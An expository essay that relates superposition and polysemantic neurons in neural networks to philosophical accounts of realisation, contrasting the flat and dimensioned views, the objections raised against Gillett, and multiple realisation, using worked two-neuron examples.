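# Flat and dimensioned realisation, and the many-to-many relation between features and neurons in superposition

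## Neurons, features and superposition

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs such as text or images into outputs through a long series of simple numerical operations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines those operations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have found that many of the units inside a network respond to several unrelated things, and that the joint activity of several units, rather than any single one, carries much of the network's information. They often describe these patterns of joint activity as made of, built from or implemented by the units. Philosophers have long studied roughly this sort of relation as composition and realisation, but it is not obvious which of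 their accounts, if any, fits a system whose units each have many roles at once.

### Neurons, directions and readouts

A network consists of layers of neurons. On each input, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The sum is the neuron's activation. Most networks then apply a simple non-linear function to it. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for the unit before that function is applied, so an activation can be negative. The example below follows this usage.

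The activation vector is the list of all the activations in a layer on one input. In a layer of two neurons, it has two entries, and we can draw it as an arrow on paper. We can't draw it for a layer of several thousand neurons, but the geometry works the same way. A direction is a fixed pattern of relative activations. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, though the second is twice as long, while (4, 3) points in a different direction.

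Suppose a layer of two neurons represents whether a sentence is in French and whether it is about money. The French feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and the money feature has direction (0.8, −0.6), both of length 1. A French sentence about the weather, with the French feature at strength 5, gives the activation vector (3, 4). An English sentence about money, with the money feature at strength 5, gives (4, −3). A French sentence about money, with both features at strength 5, gives the sum of these vectors, (7, 1).

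A neuron in the next layer with incoming weights 0.6 and 0.8 recovers the strength of the French feature by computing 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, although neither 7 nor 1 alone shows it. Another neuron, with weights 0.8 and −0.6, recovers the money feature by computing 5.6 − 0.6 = 5. Such a weighted sum is called a readout. The French readout gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 on the English sentence about money because the two directions are at right angles, meaning that their entry-by-entry products add up to zero.

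*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the starting point for most later discussion, describes whole layers in this way. If features with strengths x₁, x₂, … have directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only this last step has to be linear, so a feature's strength can still be a very complicated function of the input, such as whether a sentence is about money. The linear format is useful because a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step, using only its own weights.

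In some places in a network, the individual coordinates have no special standing, which complicates treating neurons as parts. For example, one could transform the whole space of word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) by an arbitrary invertible matrix and undo the transformation in the weights that follow. The network would behave identically, although its coordinates had changed. A function such as the ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting basis privileged, and typically reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. Describing features as made of neurons makes most sense where there is such a basis. Where the coordinates are arbitrary, the supposed parts are an artefact of the choice of coordinates.

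### Two senses of "feature"

So far "the French feature" could have meant either the pattern of activity along (0.6, 0.8) or the property of being in French. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the interpretability literature switches between these senses, and they borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind to separate them. A vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or activity along a direction. Its content is what it represents, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Vehicles, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge, have causes and effects inside the network.

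The slide between contents and vehicles is easy to find in careful work. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature, all of which define contents: any function of the input, any property of the input that humans can understand, and any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a vehicle, namely a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and makes a causal difference to its expression. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" may refer to several kinds of vehicle: a single neuron, a direction, or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some piece of behaviour).

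From here on, "feature" means a vehicle, an aspect of a network's internal activity that stands for some property of the input. That property is the feature's content. A large literature addresses the hard question of what makes activity along (0.6, 0.8) stand for French rather than for accented letters or sentences from Quebec. That question is separate from how the activity relates to the two neurons, which would be the same if the activity stood for something else, or if nobody had yet worked out what it stood for.

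### Sharing neurons and running out of them

Both neurons in the example respond to French and to money. The first has an activation of 3 for French and 4 for money. Each is therefore a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated features. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation alter the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts. The definition includes "apparently" because whether features seem related depends partly on what the observer knows. The activation of a unit that tracked entropy would rise both when a gas warmed up and when two gases mixed, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics might well call the unit polysemantic.

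The French feature is also distributed, since the joint activity of several neurons carries it, but there is no superposition here. In superposition, a layer carries more features than it has neurons, along directions that are not all at right angles. A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature must have a direction that overlaps with some of the others.

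*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about the smallest possible case, two features in a single neuron. One feature raises the activation by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. A later unit that keeps only positive values detects the first feature, and a unit that flips the sign and then keeps only positive values detects the second. This works when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel to give an activation of 0, and neither unit detects its feature. If each feature occurs independently on one input in 20, this failure occurs on one input in 400.

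The general name for such trouble is interference, the error that one active feature causes in the readout of another because their directions overlap. For a readout with weights *v* and two features with directions W₁ and W₂, the arithmetic is short:

readout = (v · W₁) x₁ + (v · W₂) x₂

Here the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. If the readout is meant for the first feature, the first term is signal and the second is what Shi and colleagues call cross-talk. In the French example the cross-talk was zero. In the one-neuron example it is as large as the signal, and the scheme is usable only because the non-linear step discards negative values and the features are rare. Even the best purely linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained in that example, however rare the features are.

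Definitions of superposition differ slightly. Shi and colleagues require that feature directions overlap and that a single decoding procedure can recover every feature to a stated accuracy, so a few overlapping features in a wide layer can count as superposition. Below, the term applies only where features outnumber neurons.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

If features outnumber neurons and every feature appears in at least one neuron, some neuron must serve more than one feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the pigeonhole principle to make this argument. The principle does not show that the features sharing a neuron are unrelated, though with many features and few neurons it would be surprising if they never were. Finding a polysemantic neuron does not establish superposition, because there are at least three other ways for a neuron to become polysemantic.

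In the French and money example, the two directions are at right angles but do not line up with the neurons. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis without losing any information. There can be a good reason for such an arrangement. For example, a layer that has to multiply two numbers *x* and *y* can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. Someone who varies *x* and *y* one at a time will find that each of these neurons responds to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the layer has enough neurons to represent them separately. It seems fair to say that the sum and the difference are the real features here and that the observer was looking for the wrong ones, but that explanation is harder to believe for a neuron that responds to both poetry and dice.

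Features may also not be directions. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 1 when the input mentions dogs, near 3 when it mentions tax, and 0 otherwise. The neuron is polysemantic, but the size of its activation distinguishes the two topics, and no single weighted sum can pick out dogs while ignoring both tax and everything else. Elhage and colleagues expect non-linear schemes to be inefficient for networks in general, but Barez and colleagues cite several studies that found representations that single directions describe badly.

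The third alternative is a compositional code with nothing that deserves to be called a feature. For example, if sixteen objects are numbered from 0 to 15, four neurons can hold an object's number in binary. Each neuron is then on for eight of the objects, which need not have anything in common. Mathematicians use such constructions to prove what small networks can represent in principle, but the constructions often need weights so extreme that training is unlikely to find them. Whether the code involves superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats a four-neuron code for sixteen coloured shapes as superposition at its maximum, because he takes each coloured shape as a feature. Someone who thinks a feature must be a reusable element that can combine with others will say that the code has no features and therefore no superposition.

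Superposition remains a plausible explanation of the polysemantic neurons in large models, but it needs its own evidence. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for these models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each competing explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

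How seriously to take the many-to-many relation between features and neurons depends on whether a change of axes would remove it. If the feature directions are merely rotated relative to the neurons, it would, and one could say that the features were separate all along and the neurons were a clumsy way of describing them. No rotation can remove the sharing when there are more features than dimensions, because some axes will then involve several features whichever axes one picks.

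### The many-to-many relation

The relation between features and neurons is many-to-many, since one neuron helps to represent many features and one feature is spread across many neurons. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic reported that both are true of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. There can be far more features than neurons. In a much smaller model, according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including ones that represent DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

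The two halves of the many-to-many relation, neurons that serve several features and features distributed over several neurons, are independent. In the one-neuron example, the neuron serves two features, and neither feature is distributed because there is only one neuron. Conversely, a feature could extend over ten neurons that served no other purpose. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, which is a reasonable description of wide layers, where the two normally occur together. Olah discusses a small code that combines both halves, in which neurons A and B together stand for green, D and E together stand for square, and each neuron responds to a few features.

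Olah uses "composition" for the way green and square combine to represent a green square. Composition relates one feature to another, and it doesn't specify how green is related to A and B. Anthropic is describing this second relation when it writes that "every feature in an AI model is made by combining neurons" and compares neurons to the letters that make up words.

Comparing neurons to the letters in a word is natural but a little misleading, because outside a crossword a printed letter belongs to only one word, whereas the neuron with an activity of 7 belonged to the French feature and the money feature at once. The two features also involved exactly the same two neurons, so if a feature were just the collection of neurons that carry it, French and money would have been one feature. They differed in the pattern of activity across the pair, which is more like a condition of the layer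 than an object with parts. It is therefore unclear what relation people mean when they say that a feature is made of neurons.

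## Flat and dimensioned accounts of realisation

### Composition and realisation

The phrase "made of" covers both composition, which relates individuals, and realisation, which relates properties. Metaphysicians distinguish the two. Planks, nails and a mast compose a ship, while the shape, density and fastening of the planks realise the ship's ability to float. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses the terms this way in *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, a summary of part of his 2020 book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*.

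Carl Gillett (2025), in *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science*, illustrates the distinction with a skeletal muscle. The muscle's cells are its parts. Its strength is a property, which the much smaller strengths of the cells, together with the connections between them, realise. Gillett uses a third term, implementation, for activities, as when the contracting of the cells implements the contracting of the muscle. He calls all three relations compositional, but below, composition refers only to the relation between parts and a whole.

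None of these relations is causation. When a muscle moves a bone, one thing acts on another over time and transfers energy to it. The cells' strengths don't act on the muscle's strength in this way. If the cells have their strengths and connections, and conditions are normal, the muscle has its strength at the same time and in the same place.

Knowing what composes a thing may not tell us what properties it has. Carbon atoms compose both diamond and graphite, but diamond scratches glass and graphite is soft enough to write with. The difference comes from the atoms' properties and relations, specifically how they bond and line up.

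### The flat view

Hilary Putnam brought the word "realisation" into the philosophy of mind in 1960. As Wilson and Craver (2006) recount in *Realization*, he compared the relation between mind and brain to the relation between an abstract computing machine and a physical device that runs it. The idea appealed to philosophers who thought mental states depended on the brain without being identical to brain states, but for decades few of them spelled out what the relation was. Gillett, who opposes the standard accounts that eventually emerged, named them "flat".

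An account of realisation is flat if it requires the realising and realised properties to belong to the same individual, and the causal powers that define the realised property to match powers that the realising property contributes. A causal power is something that a property enables its bearer to do or undergo in suitable circumstances, as sharpness enables a knife to cut bread. Most participants in this debate assume that a property's causal powers make it the property it is.

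Jaegwon Kim's version defines realisation in terms of causal roles and the properties that occupy them. To be a mousetrap, one of Wilson and Craver's examples, is to have some property that plays the causal role of turning free mice into caught or dead ones. One device plays this role by having a sprung bar and a trigger, another by having a deep pit. Being a mousetrap is therefore a second-order property, the property of having a property that plays the role. Having a sprung bar and a trigger is a first-order property that occupies the role. In the general form that Endicott (2011) gives in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, G realises F when a single object has both properties, F consists in having some property that occupies a causal role R, and G occupies R.

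Both properties belong to the trap. Kim distinguishes orders from levels. Going down a level takes us from a thing to its parts, for example from a table with a mass of ten kilograms to molecules whose tiny masses give them quite different powers. Going down an order takes us to another property of the same table. Kim also goes further than most functionalists by treating "having a property that occupies role R" as just another way of picking out the occupant, so each trap has one property with two descriptions.

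Sydney Shoemaker's version compares sets of powers instead of using roles. G realises F when the same thing has both and the powers of F are a proper subset of the powers of G. Suppose one light sensor responds to anything red and another responds only to scarlet. Being scarlet enables a flag to set off both sensors, whereas being red is enough to set off only the first. Being scarlet enables the flag to do everything that being red does, and more, so being scarlet realises being red.

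### The hardness of a diamond

In *The Dimensions of Realization* (2002), Gillett argued that the flat conditions leave out a large range of scientific cases. His main example is the hardness of a diamond. A diamond scratches glass because its carbon atoms bond strongly to their neighbours and form a rigid lattice, in which an atom can't shift without straining the bonds around it. None of the atoms is itself hard, since a single atom can neither scratch glass nor be scratched.

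Both flat conditions fail here. The bonds and positions are properties of the atoms, while the hardness is a property of the diamond. The powers differ too, since the atoms' properties let them hold neighbouring atoms in place, while hardness lets the diamond mark a window pane. So on a flat account, the bonding and alignment of the atoms don't realise the diamond's hardness, even though a materials scientist would cite them to explain it.

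Gillett called his alternative the dimensioned view. Polger and Shapiro (2008) quote his definition in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*. Under this definition, instances of the properties or relations F₁, …, Fₙ realise an instance of a property G in an individual *s* exactly when *s* has the powers that define G in virtue of powers that F₁, …, Fₙ contribute to *s* or to its constituents, but not vice versa.

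An instance of a property is its occurrence in a particular thing, such as this diamond's hardness. The definition includes relations because no atom has alignment on its own. It concerns only the powers that define G. The diamond's ability to sparkle, for example, is not part of its hardness. The words "either to *s* itself or to its constituents" let the definition cover both flat cases, in which the realising property belongs to the whole, and cases like the diamond. "In virtue of" refers to a non-causal kind of determination, and most later criticism concerns it.

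The clause "not vice versa" makes realisation run one way. The diamond's hardness depends on how its atoms bond, but not the reverse. Without this clause a property might count as realising itself, since a hard thing surely has the powers of hardness in virtue of what hardness contributes. Wilson and Craver also use asymmetry to separate realisation from identity, which always holds in both directions. The clause concerns dependence, so being able to calculate in both directions doesn't violate it. In the two-neuron layer, for example, one can compute the activations from the strengths of French and money as easily as the strengths from the activations, but this doesn't settle which depend on which.

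On this view, realisers needn't resemble what they realise. *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (Aizawa 2022) gives a simple example, the hydrogen fluoride molecule. Fluorine attracts electrons more strongly than hydrogen does, so the electrons cluster at the fluorine end and make it more negative than the hydrogen end. This imbalance of charge is the molecule's dipole moment. Each atom contributes a pull on electrons, which is not itself an imbalance of charge between the ends of a molecule.

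The potassium channel is a more elaborate case. It is a gate in a nerve cell's outer membrane, made of several protein sub-units. When the electrical charge nearby changes, the sub-units shift relative to one another and leave an opening whose chemistry lets potassium ions through quickly while blocking other ions. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett conclude that the properties of the sub-units together play the causal role of the channel's property without directly contributing any of the powers that define it. This conclusion contradicts the flat requirement of matching powers. Gillett (2010) argues further in *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization* that subset accounts can't describe the relations between qualitatively different properties on which mechanistic explanations depend.

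Piccinini disagrees, arguing that the parts of a ship collectively do everything the ship does and much else, such as holding one another together. He concludes that the ship's properties are aspects of the properties of its parts. This preserves something like Shoemaker's subset but drops the requirement that a single individual have both properties. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one considers what the parts can do individually or together. For example, a lattice of carbon atoms can scratch glass, though no single atom can. Gillett attributes that power to the diamond, while Piccinini would also attribute it to the atoms collectively.

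### Comprising powers and background conditions

In 2007 Gillett gave a new definition of realisation in two steps, which Endicott (2016) reproduces in *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization*. First, powers of the parts comprise a power of the whole, under background conditions B, if, when the parts' powers are triggered, the processes in which the parts exercise them would together implement the process in which the whole exercises its power, and not vice versa. Second, property instances in the parts realise a property instance in the whole, under B, when the powers they contribute comprise the powers that define the realised property, and not vice versa.

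For example, pressing a diamond against a window pane triggers the power of each atom in the diamond to hold its neighbours in place. As the atoms exercise these powers, the lattice keeps its shape and the glass gives way. The atoms' many processes together implement one process, the diamond's scratching the glass, and their powers comprise the diamond's power to scratch. This assumes suitable background conditions, since a diamond that gets hot enough in air will burn.

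The explicit mention of background conditions improves on the 2002 version. Aizawa points to the light-sensitive proteins in the retina, each of which absorbs a particular range of colours only at certain temperatures. At higher temperatures, the protein changes shape and its sensitivity changes too. Its amino acids are the same, but their properties no longer realise the same sensitivity.

It isn't always clear which conditions are realisers and which are background. Wilson and Craver observe that the beating of a heart depends on nerves and hormones from outside it, and conclude that the realisers of an activity may extend beyond the thing that engages in it. Under Gillett's later definition, one could instead keep the realisers inside the heart and count the nerves and hormones as background conditions. Endicott suspects that this choice often depends on the interests of whoever is asking,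 in which case two people could agree about everything that makes a heart beat and still disagree about which of those things are realisers.

### Polger and Shapiro's objections

Polger and Shapiro deny that Gillett has described realisation at all. They argue that philosophers adopted the notion to explain how there can be pains, economic exchanges and states of computing machines in a purely physical world, the explanation being that some physical things do what pains or exchanges do. How a composite object comes to have the properties that enable it to do these things is a separate question. Philosophers and scientists already had terms for answering it, including composition, constitution and mereological supervenience, the principle that a whole can't differ in its properties unless its parts differ in some way. Polger and Shapiro think Gillett has taken a word with an established meaning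 and applied it to the relations these terms already named.

They also think that his use of the diamond begs the question. No defender of a flat account proposed the properties of single carbon atoms as realisers of hardness, so excluding them doesn't count against the account. This objection seems right but limited. The diamond shows that the flat conditions don't describe how properties of parts give rise to properties of wholes, but it doesn't show that Kim or Shoemaker was trying to describe that.

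Two of their objections would still apply if the relation had a different name. The first is that Gillett's definition groups together very different ways in which parts contribute to wholes. Grains of sand contribute to a heap, gas molecules to a temperature, carbon atoms to a diamond, and a lever and screw to the working of a corkscrew, and there is no reason to expect the same relation in every case. The second is that the definition explains nothing. They argue that saying the properties of the atoms realise the diamond's hardness only repeats that the hardness depends on those properties. They compare this to the doctor in Molière who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

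By 2016 Polger and Shapiro had restated part of this as a test. An account of realisation should distinguish it from other kinds of dependence, and should not imply that it is everywhere. Aizawa replies that Gillett's account passes. On that account, realisation relates properties, constitution relates individuals, such as a cell and its organelles, and implementation relates activities, such as the contraction of a muscle and the activities of its proteins. Individuals and activities therefore aren't realised, and neither, as far as anyone has shown, are the properties of the most basic particles. Aizawa also disputes his critics' standard for judging the account. He and Gillett aim to describe the relation scientists rely on when they explain a property of a whole by properties of its parts, and they want readers to judge their account by how well it fits such explanations.

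Aizawa's reply answers the charge that everything comes out as realised. It is less effective against the charge that the account lumps different cases together, because it sorts relations by what they relate (properties, individuals or activities) and not by how the parts work together. The mass of a heap and the cork-pulling capacity of a corkscrew still both count as realised properties. This need not be a fault, since "cause" also covers a great variety of cases and it would be odd to give up the word for that reason. But someone who has established dimensioned realisation still has to find out how the parts are organised.

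As for explanatory emptiness, in *Mechanisms and explanatory realization relations* Polger distinguishes descriptive from explanatory approaches to realisation and argues that Gillett's account is incompatible with a leading account of mechanistic explanation. Other critics make the related complaint that the definition specifies when realisation occurs without explaining how. Aizawa answers that the contribution of powers is the explanation, and asks what more the critics could want. His answer is convincing for hydrogen fluoride, but mostly because he also describes what fluorine does to the electrons.

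Polger and Shapiro also argue that Gillett contradicts himself. He defines realisation in terms of property instances. An instance, such as someone's headache this morning, happens only once, so it can't occur again with a different realiser. If only instances are realised, then nothing can be multiply realised, yet everyone in the debate accepts that some things have different realisers on different occasions.

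Endicott (2010), in *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion*, points out that this argument has a gap, because defining realisation for instances doesn't commit anyone to saying that only instances have realisers. One can define the relation for properties and add a rule that extends it to their instances. For example, the bonds between a diamond's atoms realise its hardness if the property of bonding realises the property of hardness. Headaches in general can then have many sets of realisers, even though this morning's headache had only one. Kim had already used the same device for supervenience, and it seems enough to remove the contradiction.

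Polger and Shapiro propose that realisers are physical things, such as brains, that play functional roles. Aizawa (2022), in *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, argues against the version of this proposal on which an individual's belonging to a kind is itself a case of realisation. The dispute matters less for anyone who wants to know how properties of parts relate to properties of the whole, since Polger and Shapiro accept that there is such a relation but object to calling it realisation.

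### The undefined terms

Endicott accepts applying the word "realisation" to parts and wholes, but he objects in the 2016 paper that Gillett's definitions rest on undefined terms. Without "in virtue of", the 2002 definition amounts to three familiar ideas: things have properties, properties contribute powers, and the properties of parts determine the properties of wholes. An emergentist can accept all three. Emergentists hold that new powers appear in certain wholes according to brute laws, which nothing about the parts explains, but under such laws the same parts in the same arrangement would still always give the same whole. The definition therefore needs "in virtue of" to exclude emergentism and supply the explanation, and Gillett doesn't say what the phrase means. Endicott compares this to a theory of causation on which an effect exists "because of" its cause.

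The 2007 definition avoids the phrase but relies on "implement" and "ground", which Gillett also leaves undefined. "Implement" is especially awkward. Many writers use implementation as a synonym for realisation, which would make the definition circular. Those who define it usually mean a one-to-one mapping between abstract states, such as those of a program, and states of a physical machine, possibly with suitable causal connections between the physical states. The relation between a brain and its neurons is one-to-many, so it doesn't fit this definition.

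Gillett foresaw the charge of circularity and answered it in a footnote. He wanted to set out how the compositional concepts in the sciences fit together, not to replace them. Since these concepts come in packages, he thought it natural for their definitions to refer to one another. Endicott replies that including more concepts from the package widens the circle but doesn't break it. In his 2025 book, Gillett describes the whole family as joint role-filling: the roles of the components together result in the role that defines what they compose, as a team of molecules fills the role of a muscle cell. He offers this as a rough sketch and refers to fuller accounts elsewhere. In the sketch, "result in" replaces "in virtue of".

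How much this matters depends on what one wants from a definition. The physics of the lattice already explains how bonds make a diamond hard, so there the definition only has to classify something physicists understand. Someone studying a system that nobody understands yet would want the definition to help them decide whether certain properties of the parts realise a given property of the whole, and an undefined "in virtue of" doesn't help with that.

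Endicott therefore includes explanation in the definition. On his account, properties of a thing's parts realise a property of the thing, under background conditions B, if they meet two requirements. Given B, the parts' having their properties must necessitate the whole's having its property. They must also explain it in one of the ways scientists explain wholes by their parts, and not vice versa.

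Such explanations form a spectrum, which Endicott takes from the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt. The mass of a heap of sand lies at the aggregate end. It is the sum of the grains' masses, the grains don't affect one another's contributions, and swapping two of them makes no difference. Signalling between nerve cells lies at the mechanism end, because the parts have different functions and interact. If transmitter molecules swapped places with the proteins that form the ion channels, there would be no signal. This partly answers the complaint about lumping, because anyone who claims realisation must now point to an explanation of a recognisable kind.

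Tying realisation to explanation creates a difficulty, because what counts as a good explanation depends partly on what people want to know. The parts of a dinosaur's circulatory system were working long before there were anatomists. Endicott responds by making the condition hypothetical. The properties of the parts need only be ones that would help someone understand the whole if an explanation included them. People's interests may affect which facts they attend to, but not whether those facts exist.

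### Endicott's three-place account

Defenders of the flat view can also accommodate the diamond by appealing to a structural property of the diamond itself, that of consisting of carbon atoms with particular bonds and positions. Gillett named this property COMBO. It belongs to the diamond, as hardness does, and it contributes the power to scratch glass, so it meets both flat conditions.

Gillett gives two reasons for rejecting COMBO. First, it is a property of the diamond, not of any atom or quark, so it itself needs explaining by parts. Second, it looks redundant. Biologists explain the opening of an ion channel by the movements of its sub-units. They don't mention a further property of consisting of sub-units that have moved in this way, and Gillett finds adding one "almost perversely profligate".

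Endicott agrees that parts must explain COMBO, but points out that something can be explained and still exist. He proposes a three-place relation in which a structural property G realises a functional property F of the same system in virtue of properties P₁, …, Pₙ of the system's parts. For example, a diamond's lattice structure realises its hardness in virtue of the properties of its atoms. A computer's structure of logic gates realises its capacity to process an argument containing "or" in virtue of what the individual circuits can do.

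On this picture, the properties of the parts determine G, and G determines F. A dimensioned account describes the first step, explaining how the system comes to have something that can play F's causal role. A flat account describes the second, specifying what sort of property F is by giving that role. Combining the accounts also answers Shoemaker's objection that a realiser should be sufficient for what it realises, and no property of a single atom is sufficient for hardness. The properties of all the atoms are sufficient together, and G is sufficient by itself.

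Endicott answers the charge of redundancy by arguing that structural properties are useful for comparing theories. Voltage-sensitive gates occur in electrical engineering as well as in nerve cells. To say which part of the cell corresponds to the engineer's gate, a biologist will mention the open channel as a whole, in addition to its sub-units. This is a good reason to describe the channel by its structure, but an opponent could use the same description and still deny that it picks out anything beyond the sub-units and their relations.

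Polger and Shapiro reject settling the dispute by saying that there are simply two kinds of realisation. They liken this to saying that China has a different kind of democracy from the West. Their objection is weaker against Endicott's proposal than it may seem, because as well as letting both sides use the word, he claims that what the flat theorist describes depends on what Gillett describes. One could accept that claim and still reserve "realisation" for either of the two relations.

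Wilson and Craver think the term "realisation" has to serve two people with different aims, whom they call the Metaphysician of Mind and the Cognitive Scientist. The metaphysician wants to know whether the mind is anything over and above the physical world, and hopes that realisation will clarify how mental states can have effects or take different physical forms. The cognitive scientist wants to know which neural structures matter for a given capacity, how they vary between populations, and how they produce it step by step. Showing that the hippocampus is involved in memory for events does little to settle whether the mind is physical, and a general solution to the mind-body problem might do nothing to explain how a person with schizophrenia comes to hear voices. Wilson and Craver accept that the two may end up with different concepts of realisation, though they would regard a deep incompatibility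 between those concepts as "a sort of intellectual disaster".

The cognitive scientist's concept of realisation is selective, unlike composition. Specifying what Wilson and Craver call the material realisation of an entity means listing everything within its boundaries, but explaining an activity requires leaving some things out. An account of how a nerve cell's sodium channel opens includes the charged helices that rotate when the voltage changes and omits the regions that keep other ions from passing, although these are also parts of the channel. Similarly, a complete list of the neurons in a layer might not show which of them contribute to a given feature.

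## Multiple realisation, its converse and complex realisation

### Several realisers for one property

Humans, birds and octopuses can probably all feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If they can, pain is an example of multiple realisation, in which relevantly different lower-level properties realise the same higher-level property on different occasions. Philosophers became interested in the idea because it seemed to show that psychology could not be reduced to biology or physics.

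In 1967, Hilary Putnam used multiple realisation to argue against the identity theory, which holds that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. If pain were identical to a particular physical-chemical state, every creature in pain would have to be in that state, whether it was a person or an octopus. Putnam thought this very unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that he needed only one mental kind with two different physical realisers. The identity theory was a claim about all mental kinds, and one kind can't be identical to two different kinds.

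Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. Reductionists hoped to derive the laws of economics, for example, from those of physics using bridge laws, which would pair each economic kind with a physical kind. But money can be metal discs, printed paper or entries in a computer, and almost anything else could serve in the right society. The physical half of the bridge law for money would be an endless list of unrelated things, and no law of physics covers them as a group. Fodor still thought that every payment was a physical event, but he denied that payments in general were a physical kind.

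A common reply is that reduction can proceed case by case. David Lewis pointed out that the winning lottery number can be 03 one week and 61 another. Pain could likewise be one state in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature seems to work like this. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and in a solid, where molecules can only vibrate in place, it is a different property of them. Even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Yet temperature is a textbook example of successful reduction. Similarly, two neural networks might carry a French feature on quite different neurons, and a researcher could still explain each network's feature by its own neurons.

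Some philosophers have concluded from multiple realisation that facts about the brain hardly matter to psychology. Aizawa and Gillett reject this inference. The realisers of a property must jointly result in the powers that define it, so a well-supported theory of either the realisers or the property rules out some theories of the other.

### Which differences count

Any two brains differ in some respect, so a claim of multiple realisation depends on a test for which differences matter. Aizawa and Gillett (2011), in *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, base their test on the dimensioned view. On this test, a property is multiply realised if it has different sets of realisers in two cases and both sets are at the same scientific level.

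Water and hydrogen fluoride molecules, for example, both have an uneven distribution of charge. The realisers in water include oxygen's pull on electrons and the angle of about 105 degrees between the two bonds, whereas hydrogen fluoride has fluorine instead of oxygen and only one bond. A headache, by contrast, has realisers among the properties of neurons and among the properties of the molecules inside them. Without the requirement about levels, that one headache would count as multiply realised merely because scientists can describe its basis in coarser or finer detail.

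According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro require multiply realised things to be "differently the same". The differences between the realisers must be among the features that give both things their shared function, and must go beyond any differences in how the two things perform it. Two corkscrews may differ in colour, or one may be steel and the other aluminium, but these differences are irrelevant because both pull corks in the same way.

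A well-known experiment on ferrets fails this test. The experimenters redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets. Shapiro concluded that the difference between the brains explained only the difference in vision. He and Polger do accept as a real case of multiple realisation camera eyes, which have a single lens, and the compound eyes of insects, which have many.

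The two tests give different results for human colour vision. The light-sensitive proteins in the retina's cones vary slightly among people with normal colour vision. Aizawa and Gillett count these variants as different realisers of the same property. Polger and Shapiro reply that the variants merely correspond to small differences in how people see colour.

Differences that cancel out make a stronger case for multiple realisation. According to Aizawa and Gillett, a cone's sensitivity to light depends on the length of the segment that holds its pigment, the concentration of the pigment, and the sensitivity of each pigment molecule. A long segment with a low concentration of pigment could therefore be as sensitive as a short one with a higher concentration. Aizawa calls this multiple realisation by compensatory differences. It ought to satisfy Polger and Shapiro as well, because the difference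 in concentration keeps the overall sensitivity the same despite the difference in length.

Neurons can compensate for one another in the same way. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, the French feature had strength 5 when the activations were 3 and 4, and again when they were 7 and 1, because the rise in the first activation made up for the fall in the second. If these activations realise the French feature, then a single network realises it differently in different sentences.

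### The eyes of mammals and octopuses

Flat and dimensioned accounts can lead to different counts of the same case. Mammals and octopuses both have camera eyes, but their eyes evolved separately. A mammal's retina grows out of the tissue that forms its brain, whereas an octopus's eye forms from folds of skin. Mammals focus by changing the shape of the lens, and octopuses by moving it back and forth.

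On the dimensioned account, properties of an eye's parts realise its ability to focus on objects at different distances. In a mammal, these properties include the elasticity of the lens and the pull of the muscle that changes its shape. In an octopus, they include the pull of the muscles that move a stiffer lens. No muscle can focus anything by itself, but each set of properties gives an eye that ability. Because the sets are different, the ability has two realisations.

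On a flat account, the realiser must be a property of the whole eye, and its powers must match those of the property it realises. Shapiro argued in 2000 that anyone who claims multiple realisation then faces a dilemma. If all that matters is that the eye can focus light from various distances on the retina, both eyes have this property and there is only one realiser. If the method of focusing matters too, the eyes differ in their causally relevant properties, and they belong to two functional kinds with little in common beyond dull generalisations such as "eyes enable animals to see". Gillett replied in 2003 that the argument assumes the flat view without defending it.

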